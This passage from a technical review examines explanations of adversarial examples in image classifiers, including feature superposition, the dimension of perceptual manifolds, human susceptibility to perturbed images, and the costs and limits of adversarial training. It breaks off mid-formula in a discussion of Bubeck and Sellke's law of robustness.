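Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on a task like this one, with up to 90 classes and a third as many hidden dimensions as classes, and compared the perturbations that PGD found with the predicted ones. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in ten and 0.92 for 90 in 30. In the largest network, perturbations found by a search that uses no gradients still had a similarity of 0.55 to the predicted ones.

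This agreement is weak evidence that overlapping directions cause the vulnerability. The predicted attack is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients, so the two should agree in a linear network whether or not the directions overlap. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also note that the attack formula doesn't by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

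The experiments that varied the amount of compression are more informative. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many hidden dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example. Any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the true class. With two hidden dimensions, robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.2 was 98.7% for two classes, 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. More classes also make the task harder, but that can't be the main reason accuracy fell, because a network with ten classes in five dimensions reached 87.2%.

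In another check, one class's direction was kept at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not affect that class's inputs.

So superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, at least a small one. But Shi and colleagues note that the network with no adversarial examples was wider, so the evidence doesn't show whether a network of the original width would also have none if it stored just as many features with less overlap.

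### Why attacks would transfer

The best attack depends only on the angles between directions. If a second network uses the same arrangement but rotated, the rotation cancels out in Eᵀ(w_k − w_j), so the same perturbation is best against both. A network with a different arrangement can be immune to this perturbation. For example, a network that places the five classes around the circle in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3 is just as accurate as the first, but the perturbation in the table does not change either of its hidden numbers.

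Transfer should then depend on whether separate training runs produce the same arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues proposed that correlations in the data determine whether they do, because training keeps interference low between features that often occur together. They trained networks on three kinds of data and measured how similar the angles were across networks with different random starting weights. The similarity figures here are for six classes in two dimensions.

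| Data | Similarity of angles | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | 0.18 | 5% |
| Inputs that occur in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Classes in a ring, with neighbours often active together | 0.92 | 98% |

Ilyas and colleagues also traced transfer to the data, but they attributed it to fragile patterns that different networks learn. If compression causes transfer, no single input has to be a fragile pattern, as long as the networks compress the inputs in the same way. Compression could also explain why Li, Wang and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between training methods, if different methods arrange the same features differently, which nobody has shown.

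### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

The features of a real image network are mostly unknown, so Stevinson and colleagues instead used the readout directions of the classes, which are the weights of the last layer. They trained vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and compare the patches with one another, and inserted a bottleneck of two to ten numbers just before the ten CIFAR-10 scores.

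For each successful attack, they used gradients to calculate how far the perturbation pushed each class's score. They compared this with the overlap between each class's readout and the difference w_t − w_s, where s is the original class and t the wrong one. They excluded s and t, since including them would have inflated the correlation. In one example, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse", as the overlaps predicted.

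The table gives the average overlap (the absolute cosine between two readout directions), the correlation, and the accuracy with and without an attack at ε = 2/255.

| Numbers in the bottleneck | Average overlap | Correlation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

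In a ResNet-50, the correlation also fell as the bottleneck widened, from 0.80 to 0.33, so the pattern isn't limited to vision transformers. But a narrow bottleneck would produce some of this correlation whatever made the attack easy. With a bottleneck of two, all ten scores depend on the same two numbers, so any attack that moves these numbers from "truck" towards "car" will change the other eight scores in roughly the predicted pattern.

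The last column counts against the stronger claim that superposition is the main cause. Widening the bottleneck cut the overlap to a fifth, but robust accuracy barely changed. Of the images the network classified correctly without an attack, the share it still classified correctly under attack fell from 20% to 15%.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude from the same figures that limited capacity isn't the only reason the networks are fragile. Accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the bottleneck widened, while robust accuracy stayed low. Their conclusion seems right, but the figures also show that a network with little overlap between its classes can be just as easy to attack as one with more. The experiment didn't control for overlap between unnamed features in earlier layers, which could still be responsible.

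A network can develop a bottleneck even if it wasn't designed with one. Weight decay, which works much like the L2 penalty that Melamed and colleagues studied, also makes the activations vary along fewer directions. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with 384-dimensional activations and no added bottleneck, and measured their effective dimension, the number of directions that accounted for 95% of the variance. As they raised weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, the effective dimension fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

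They suggest that standard regularisation may inadvertently make networks vulnerable. The correlations show that attacks take the predicted form when weight decay is strong, but they don't measure whether the network has become easier to attack, and in the bottleneck experiment the two did not go together.

### Does robustness reduce superposition?

If overlap causes the weakness, adversarial training should reduce overlap. Elhage and colleagues tested this briefly and found that it did, but eliminating superposition completely took attacks as large as 80% of the input's length. Gorton and Lewis tested it further by training 30 toy networks, each with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, on data of varying sparsity. They then trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features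 per dimension. In one comparison, the average overlap in the ordinary network was about twice that in the robust one.

The amount of superposition didn't fully explain how vulnerable the networks were. Vulnerability dropped sharply when the features formed opposite pairs, even though each dimension still held two features. One possible reason is that activating one feature in a pair can only lower its partner's reading, and the ReLU turns negative readings into zero, so an attacker can't use one to make the other appear when it's absent. Adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their level of superposition predicted. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are safer than others.

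For ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis had to measure superposition indirectly, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns a large set of directions and reconstructs a layer's activations as a combination of a few of them. With the number of active directions fixed, the autoencoder reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition, reasoning that fewer features with less overlap are easier to reconstruct, and say they can't think of another explanation. Another possible explanation is that the activations of robust networks vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if no features overlapped. Shi and colleagues also warn that nobody has tested what else might affect this measure.

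The autoencoders also showed that, in the last group of layers, a clean image activated 126 directions on average and an image attacked with PGD activated 351. One would expect this increase if the attack used many features to disturb others. But images altered by the one-step attack activated only 128. An attack may not need to activate extra features, or the higher number for PGD may partly reflect how unusual its images are.

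Stevinson and colleagues ran a simpler test on a large vision transformer, replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and then running the rest of the network. If the attack worked through something the autoencoder's directions don't capture, the reconstruction should have removed it. Accuracy on successfully attacked images rose only from 0% to between 1% and 11%, depending on the layer. The attack therefore still works when activations are rebuilt from ordinary features, though this doesn't show that interference produced it.

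### When robust networks have more features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can have the opposite effect. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features instead of measuring reconstruction error. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation, the effective number of features is

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

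Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one of them has 97% and the others have 1% each, F is only about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. A value above 1 means the layer holds more features than it can keep separate. In toy networks with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the value calculated directly from the weights.

They then adversarially trained many networks of different sizes on tasks of varying difficulty. The effective number of features rose to as much as twice that of an ordinary network on two-class tasks, but fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Single-layer networks with eight hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number in the later layers rose up to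 fourfold. This increase disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks become robust by adding features if they have spare capacity and by dropping features if they don't. This might reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18 had to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes and so had less capacity to spare. The two measures also differ, and either could be misleading. The feature count depends on the autoencoder's settings, and a higher count doesn't necessarily mean more overlap, since a layer can add features without crowding them as long as the count stays below the number of neurons. Some results remain unexplained, such as why moderate adversarial training on three-class tasks increased the number of features while stronger training reduced it.

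Even where adversarial training reduces superposition, the reduction may not be what makes the network robust. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. The dropped features had higher average interference than the ones the network kept, which tended to form nearly opposite pairs. If this explanation is right, Gorton and Lewis's result in ResNet18 could be a side effect of losing non-robust features.

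### Is superposition the main cause?

Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples. They argue in part that it could explain every major fact about them. Perturbations would look like noise because they combine many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. Making a network robust would reduce its performance because the network has to give up some of the capacity it gained by sharing dimensions. Robust networks would be easier to interpret because each neuron has fewer features to represent.

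Storing many features in few dimensions could also explain why a network trained on perturbed images, with labels that match only the perturbations, learns to classify clean images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain combinations of useful features, and the pentagon example shows how this might work. If the attacker picks the target class at random, the perturbations towards class 2 average out to a multiple of Eᵀv₂, the pattern the network uses to score class 2. A new classifier that learned these patterns would classify clean inputs much as the original network does.

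The explanation is less secure for shifted labels, which were the better test. Suppose the target is always the next class around the pentagon. A new linear classifier built from the average perturbations would score a clean class 1 input higher for class 5 than for class 1. If the overlaps were much smaller than in the pentagon, the correct class would score highest. So superposition can account for that result too, but only for some arrangements of the features.

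Superposition explains many facts, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because several other accounts explain most of the same facts. Vulnerability also clearly occurs without superposition. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary needs only two input coordinates and one linear score. The averaging network is fragile too, although it doesn't store the individual clusters. Stevinson and colleagues accept that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. They expect it to matter most where capacity is limited and say it may be secondary elsewhere.

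How often networks have more features than dimensions depends on what counts as a feature. ImageNet classifiers such as ResNet-18 compute 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers, so the directions for different classes must overlap. A CIFAR-10 network with hundreds of dimensions has more than enough for its ten classes, but it is no harder to fool. If superposition is the main cause there, the overlap must be among features in the hidden layers, such as textures and parts, and nobody has a complete list of these features or their directions. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unclear how common this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest changing the architecture to limit superposition and then measuring robustness, which would test directly whether superposition causes the vulnerability.

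Superposition and fragile patterns in the data can overlap as explanations. In the pentagon, the network's score for class 2 predicts the label well, and a small perturbation can reverse it, so it is a non-robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition. The network created this feature by compressing five robust inputs into two numbers. The two explanations differ in how much a wider network would help. A wide enough network could give each of the five inputs its own dimension and stop being fragile, but if photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, ordinary training rewards a network of any width for using them.

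## Does the gap between machine and human perception explain adversarial examples?

Networks classify most photographs the way people do, but photographs are a tiny part of the space of possible images. A network can classify an image as a cat with high confidence even when it looks like television static to a person. Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples come from this disagreement. They say a network classifies so many images as cats that any picture of something else is close to one of them.

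### Measuring what a network accepts as a cat

They define a network's perceptual manifold for class c as

{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > p₀ }

where D is the number of pixel values, p(c | x) is the probability that the network assigns to the class, and p₀ is usually 0.9. (A manifold is normally a smooth surface, but here it is just a set.)

Salvatore and colleagues sample the set by filling an image with random values between 0 and 1 and running a search like PGD that raises the probability of the class. The search has no perturbation budget and stops as soon as the probability passes p₀.

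They measure the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio is

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th of their principal directions. If the samples vary equally along 100 directions and not at all along the rest, the ratio is 100.

The other measure, the two-nearest-neighbour dimension, uses the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second distance is typically 2^(1/d) times the first, which is 2 times on a line but only 1.035 times in 20 dimensions. The two measures can disagree. For example, points on a circle have a participation ratio of 2 but a two-nearest-neighbour dimension of 1, because a single angle locates each point. In high dimensions, the neighbour estimate is too low unless the number of samples is extremely large, so the large values below are lower bounds.

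| Images | Pixel values | Participation ratio | Neighbour dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Perceptual manifold, standard WideResNet | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Perceptual manifold, most robust networks | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Larger photographs of one kind of scene | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
| Perceptual manifold, CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

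CLIP is a network that learns to match pictures with captions, so its perceptual manifold for a caption is the set of images that match that caption closely enough. The manifolds for "a photo of a bedroom" and a meaningless string of letters had practically the same dimension. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch between machine and human perception exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

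Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. Most samples looked like noise, even those from fairly robust networks. But a network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, the classes where its participation ratios were lowest (between 80 and 140). ImageNet networks showed the same trend, and samples from the more robust ones contained textures and parts of objects.

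### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues replace the perceptual manifold with a d-dimensional ellipsoid, centred at a random point in the D-dimensional space of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max{ 0, √(d/6) − R }²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and the second from any distance left over in the directions in which it does.

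In their simulation, D is 3,072 and the radii are spread evenly between 6 and 30, so R is about 19.3. With d = 10, the first term is 3,062/6, or about 510, and the second is zero, which agrees with their value of about 500 for low dimensions. With d = 3,072, the first term is zero and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, but they give about 50. The formula's result is too low because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Solving for the nearest point on an ellipsoid with these radii gives about 52, so their figure is right and the formula is a poor approximation at full dimension.

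The model brings the other class much closer, but even a squared distance of 11 is too far for an attacker. A perturbation within the usual limit of 8/255 has a squared length of at most 3.0.

The distance given by the formula also depends on the set's size as much as on its dimension. A ball of radius 1 that spans every dimension would still lie at a squared distance of about 468 from a typical image, hardly closer than a ten-dimensional ellipsoid.

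Taken literally, the formula also predicts too much robustness for networks in the middle of the range. A squared distance of 3.0 requires at least 3,054 dimensions. One of the 18 networks had a participation ratio of 1,397 for dogs, which would put a random image at a squared distance of at least 279, yet it classified only 43% of test images correctly under attack. It reached that accuracy while its ratio for frogs was 3,016, meaning that class still filled nearly the whole space.

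One reason for the mismatch is that an attack only has to give a wrong class the highest score, which doesn't require 90% confidence. Robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence to the photographs they classify correctly, whereas standard networks often assign 95% or more. A 90% threshold therefore selects ordinary images for a standard network but exceptional ones for a robust network. This difference in confidence could explain some of the fall in dimension.

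### Cause or restatement?

The random noise that the samples started from can explain the figure of 3,060. Salvatore and colleagues used a million samples, each of which began as random noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, a little below 3,072 because the sample is finite. If a standard network needs only a tiny change to become confident that noise is a cat, the samples remain almost identical to the noise they started from, so they have nearly the same dimension.

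For a standard network, then, the measurement mostly confirms that noise images are easy to perturb, which is the weakness the dimension was supposed to explain. Salvatore and colleagues separately predicted that the perceptual manifolds of robust networks would lie further from random images, and found that they do. This is less independent support than it appears, because when the search has to travel further, the samples contain less of the original noise and more of whatever pattern the network responds to, which also lowers their dimension.

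The choice of starting images matters for the same reason. Images of a single colour vary in only three ways, so a search that started from them and made only tiny changes would find about three dimensions for the same network and class.

The estimate for humans has the opposite bias and is too low. Salvatore and colleagues use natural photographs to represent everything that people would call a cat, but people also recognise cats in drawings, in silhouettes and through heavy noise. Strictly, the human set has all 3,072 dimensions too, because a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after any change too small to see. Measuring the network in the same way, using only the photographs that it confidently calls cats, would also give a dimension of about 10.

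Another problem with the CLIP result is that the sampled set leaves out typical photographs of the thing described. Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity of 0.6 between image and caption, but a real photograph of a cat scores only about 0.3 against a caption such as "an image of a cat", and noise scores about 0.25. The result shows that an optimiser can push CLIP towards any text, which is a real weakness, but it doesn't measure what CLIP normally treats as a bedroom.

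An earlier study with two of the same authors found a relationship in the other direction. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), networks whose classes had higher dimensions coped better with random noise, blur and other corruptions. The researchers estimated a class's dimension by cutting random flat slices of increasing dimension through image space and searching each slice for an image that the network assigned to the class with at least 50% probability. CIFAR-10 image space has 3,072 dimensions, so if the search first succeeds in slices of 20 dimensions, the class has about 3,072 − 20 = 3,052. Every CIFAR-10 class came out above 3,000, and dimensions were higher in wider networks and those with more training data.

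Fort and colleagues didn't measure adversarial robustness, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but together they make it unlikely that lower dimension is good in itself. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes, which alone would make it harder to turn noise into a confident "cat".

Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features can't fully explain adversarial examples, because robust networks compress the entire perceptual manifold rather than ignoring particular features. But this compression is also what we would expect if Ilyas and colleagues are right. A network that has stopped using thousands of faint patterns needs larger and more structured changes before it becomes confident, so its samples would vary along fewer directions.

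Their evidence shows that standard networks confidently classify vast numbers of images that mean nothing to people, partly because a CIFAR-10 classifier has no "none of these" option. They didn't test whether lowering the dimension would itself make networks robust.

### Can adversarial examples fool people?

The argument assumes that people don't share the weakness. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this by giving people very little time to look. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, because perturbations that fool many networks transfer better. They also gave each network an initial layer that imitates the eye's blurred vision away from the centre of gaze. The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and chose between two classes,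 such as cat and dog.

The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32 out of 255, four times the usual limit. People made more mistakes on these images than on images with the same perturbation turned upside down, a change that hardly affects networks when added to an image. In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They picked the attacker's class more than half the time, so the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to see.

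The effect on accuracy was modest. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that in an experiment of the same design, the perturbations raised the error rate by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. In a version with cats and dogs and no time limit, the error rate was still 13.5%, against 8.9%. They acknowledge that some of the effect may come from perturbations this large covering important parts of the picture.

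Their main experiments used smaller perturbations, from 2 to 16 out of 255, and gave participants unlimited time. Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side and chose which looked more like a given class. In one experiment, for example, a photograph of an omelette might be perturbed towards "cat" in one version and towards a different class in the other. Neither version looks like a cat, so recognising the omelette doesn't help participants choose. With a perturbation of only 2, people chose the version that the networks rated as more like the class 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A network that wasn't used to make the images chose that version 85.3% of the time.

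A difference of two points is statistically reliable with nearly 400 participants, and the difference grew with the size of the perturbation. The perturbations slightly bias people's guesses when they are forced to choose, but don't change what they see in the picture. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked what a perturbed picture showed, participants made few errors, even at a perturbation size of 16.

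If people respond slightly to the same perturbations as networks, they also pick up at least some of the fragile patterns in the data. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that both are sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. People and networks would then differ in how much weight they give these regularities, which a comparison of dimensions doesn't measure.

It is less clear whether people can make sense of images that look like noise, which make up most of a standard network's perceptual manifold. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone found that people could often predict the label a network would give to an adversarial image, even one resembling television static. Dujmović and colleagues disputed this in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). They attributed much of the agreement between people and networks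 to educated guesses from superficial cues such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of images and answer options, agreement dropped to near chance.

### Stronger attacks on human perception

Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks may fool people more effectively than those made with ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this with ResNet50 networks in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect. With an L2 budget of 30 and a network adversarially trained at a budget of 3, participants chose something other than the original category about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, they chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

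Random noise of the same length doesn't affect people's answers, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. So human perception, like a network's, is far more sensitive in some directions than a test with random noise would show. The results barely changed between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, so short viewing doesn't explain this sensitivity.

An L2 budget of 30 is large, though, since a per-pixel limit of 8/255 allows an L2 length of at most 12.2 for images of this size. Perturbations also had to be about twice as large to have a similar effect on people as on a separately trained robust network of the same kind.

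Many of these images aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense. If an attacker alters a picture of a dog until most people see a bird, the attacker has arguably drawn a bird, and a network that answers "bird" is right. This limits how much robustness anyone should want. At an L2 budget of 30, a classifier that never changed its answer would often disagree with people. People may also differ from one another in where they draw the boundaries between categories. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that images on a network's decision boundary look different to different people.

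### What human vision proves

Elsayed and colleagues point out that if the brain could resist a class of adversarial examples, this would prove that a machine could do so by a similar mechanism. The brain's apparent success is partly true by definition, because an input counts as adversarial only if a person would still judge it correctly. But nobody has shown a way to make an unhurried observer see a different object in a clear photograph by changing each pixel by at most 8/255. This is good evidence that it is possible to label photographs accurately and keep the labels stable against every attack tried so far, and it counts against any claim that high-dimensional inputs make such stability impossible.

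It is much weaker evidence that the brain has no adversarial examples of its own. Nobody can compute gradients through a brain, so every attack on people has had to transfer from a network. Nakkiran's attack almost always fooled the network it was made for but hardly ever fooled another one. A researcher who could test a network only with images this attack had made for other networks would have wrongly judged it almost perfectly robust.

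Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge two possible reasons why small perturbations don't fool people who have time to look. The brain's feedback connections, which most image networks lack, may make it truly robust given enough time. Or they may make it so different from a network that perturbations designed for networks don't transfer, while others that would fool people remain undiscovered. Experiments that used robust networks to design perturbations give the second explanation some support, because they exposed a sensitivity in people that earlier experiments had missed. Gaziv and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower bound on human sensitivity.

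They also cite recordings from the visual system of monkeys, in experiments that came closer to a direct attack. Individual sites were about as sensitive to adversarial perturbations as units in the deep layers of adversarially trained networks. If human brains are similar, people's stable answers may come from combining many parts that are not very robust on their own.

Even if people are robust, that doesn't show that a network can become robust by learning from labelled photographs. Veerabadran and colleagues list several differences that could account for the gap: people learn from richer experience, use vision for many purposes besides naming objects, perceive scenes in three dimensions and have feedback connections throughout the visual cortex. Experiments on people can't separate these explanations, because every participant has all of these advantages.

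## Can adversarial training with more data and compute close the gap?

Adversarial training tries to make a network robust using only labelled photographs. Mądry and colleagues described it as a min-max problem, in which the attack maximises the loss within the budget and training adjusts the weights to minimise that maximum. If training brought the maximum close to zero for an image, no attack within the budget could succeed on it. PGD can miss the maximum, but when Mądry and colleagues ran it from many random starting points, it reached similar losses. They took this to suggest that other gradient-based attacks wouldn't do much better.

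### What it costs to train

In adversarial training, every weight update needs a new attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) counts the compute for a common version with ten PGD steps. The unit is one forward pass, in which the network computes its answer for an image. An ordinary update takes about 3 units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass that computes the gradients. Each PGD step takes 2, because it needs gradients for the image but not for the weights, so ten steps take 20. One more forward pass computes the network's answer to the clean image. The update itself takes 6, because the loss compares the answers to the clean and attacked images. The total is 27 units, nine times as much as an ordinary update.

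*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) introduced the TRADES loss, which adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to β times a measure of how much the attack changes the network's output. A larger β gives more weight to robustness relative to clean accuracy.

Some versions of adversarial training need less compute. By the same count, one attack step followed by an ordinary update takes 5 units, less than twice the usual 3. Wong, Rice and Kolter trained a small network in roughly this way in *Fast Is Better than Free* (2020). RobustBench lists its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as 43.21%, almost as high as the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' much larger network.

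### Side effects

Adversarial training overfits in an unusual way. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. In ordinary training, clean test accuracy usually doesn't fall like this, even when training continues for a long time. They also found that stopping at the peak did as well as almost every improvement to adversarial training published by then. On RobustBench, their early-stopped network scores 53.42% and Zhang and colleagues' TRADES network scores 53.08%, which fits this finding, although the early-stopped network is wider.

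Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kinds of perturbation used in training. For example, an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can change one pixel value by half its range, far more than the 8/255 allowed in training with an L∞ budget of that size. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Worst-case accuracy across the attacks was below random guessing, though this is a demanding standard because a single weakness is enough to fail it.

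Adversarial training has mixed effects on accuracy when images are corrupted by ordinary causes such as fog, blur or noise. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog added. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. One explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog disturbs. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of blur, noise and weather. One network trained against L∞ attacks scored 82.82% on these corruptions, compared with 73.46% for an ordinary network, though it also had extra training images.

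Adversarial training also has a more welcome side effect on the input gradient, which shows how the loss responds to each pixel. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found that this gradient, viewed as an image, often traces the edges of the object in adversarially trained networks, whereas in ordinary networks it looks like noise. This makes sense if training has removed the network's sensitivity to patterns that a tiny change can reverse. The network is then left sensitive to patterns that take a visible change to reverse, which is also why perturbations made with robust networks can fool people.

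### Is the loss of clean accuracy inevitable?

Tsipras and colleagues argued that some of the loss of accuracy is inherent, and proved it for a simple artificial task. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has d weak features, each with mean η times the label and standard deviation 1. If η = 3/√d, the sign of the weak features' average matches the label more than 99% of the time. For d = 3,072, η is only about 0.054.

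An attacker who may change each value by 2η, or about 0.11, can make the weak features of a positive input look like those of a negative one. If the positive input's strong feature is correct, the attacked input looks exactly like a clean negative input whose strong feature is wrong. Inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of clean data, and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy gets only 1% of the data wrong, so it can misclassify at most a fifth of them. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without the attack. More training data can't help, because the theorem applies to every possible classifier.

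In this task the two classes overlap once the attacker has moved the inputs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) questioned whether the same is true of photographs. It measured the L∞ distance between CIFAR-10 training images with different labels, and the closest pair was about 0.21 apart, nearly seven times the usual attack budget of 8/255. With gaps this wide, a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest member could be both perfectly accurate and robust. The paper concluded that current training methods cause the trade-off, because the networks they produce either change their answers too abruptly or don't generalise well enough.

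Their measurement is less decisive than it sounds. The L∞ distance between two images is the largest difference among 3,072 values, so almost any two photographs are far apart by this measure. Distances between images in the data set also don't show how close a photograph of a cat comes to some possible picture of a dog outside it.

The history of adversarial training mostly supports Yang and colleagues, though. On clean images, RobustBench's ordinary comparison network scores 94.78%, Mądry and colleagues' robust network scored 87.14%, and the most robust network now on the list scores 93.68%. Clean and robust accuracy have risen together, so most of the original loss in clean accuracy can't have been inherent in the images.

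Part of that improvement comes from larger networks and more data, which would also help an ordinary network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, first against the best ordinary model on record and then against an ordinary model with the same or a closely related architecture.

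| Task | Robust models | Against the best ordinary model | Against a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The gap to the best ordinary model shrinks to 5.9 points for the ten most robust models on CIFAR-10, but it is still 21.2 points for the ten most robust on CIFAR-100. A robust model beat its matched ordinary one only in isolated cases, by at most 0.4 points.

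The comparison with the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, since that model may have a better architecture. Matching the architecture can understate the loss, because some of the robust networks trained on millions of additional images and their ordinary counterparts did not. Bunzel also had to use a related architecture for about half of the matches. A fairer test would train the same network on the same data with and without adversarial training.

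### Why robustness may need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. In their main example, the two classes are Gaussian distributions centred at θ* and −θ*. Each of the d coordinates of θ* is about 1 in size, and the noise on each coordinate has a standard deviation of up to order d^(1/4).

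Here, a learner can get an accurate classifier from one labelled example by using the example itself as the weights. These weights are very noisy, but on a new input the noise mostly cancels, while the d small contributions from θ* add up. Under an L∞ attack the noise no longer cancels, because the attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so the learner needs on the order of ε²√d examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better, because with fewer than about ε²√d / ln(d) examples, any algorithm's robust accuracy is close to that of guessing.

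The result depends on how the data are distributed. In the second data model, every coordinate is either +1 or −1, and rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any attack with ε below 1. One training example is again enough if the classifier includes this rounding step. No such simple step undoes attacks on photographs, so they may be closer to the first model.

RobustBench's entries for CIFAR-10 show a large benefit from more data. In 2020, one research team trained the WideResNet-70-16 architecture with and without extra images. Robust accuracy rose from 57.14% to 65.87% with the extra images. In 2023, a network with the same architecture reached 70.69% after training with 50 million images generated by a diffusion model.

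Such a generator can learn from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images alone, in which case the extra data contain no new photographs. The generated images may still help because the generator has captured how natural images vary, and because a network that rarely trains on the same image twice is less likely to overfit.

### Why it may need more parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a "law of robustness" in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. If a network with p parameters fits n training points in d dimensions, its output must somewhere change at a rate of at least about

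√( nd / p )

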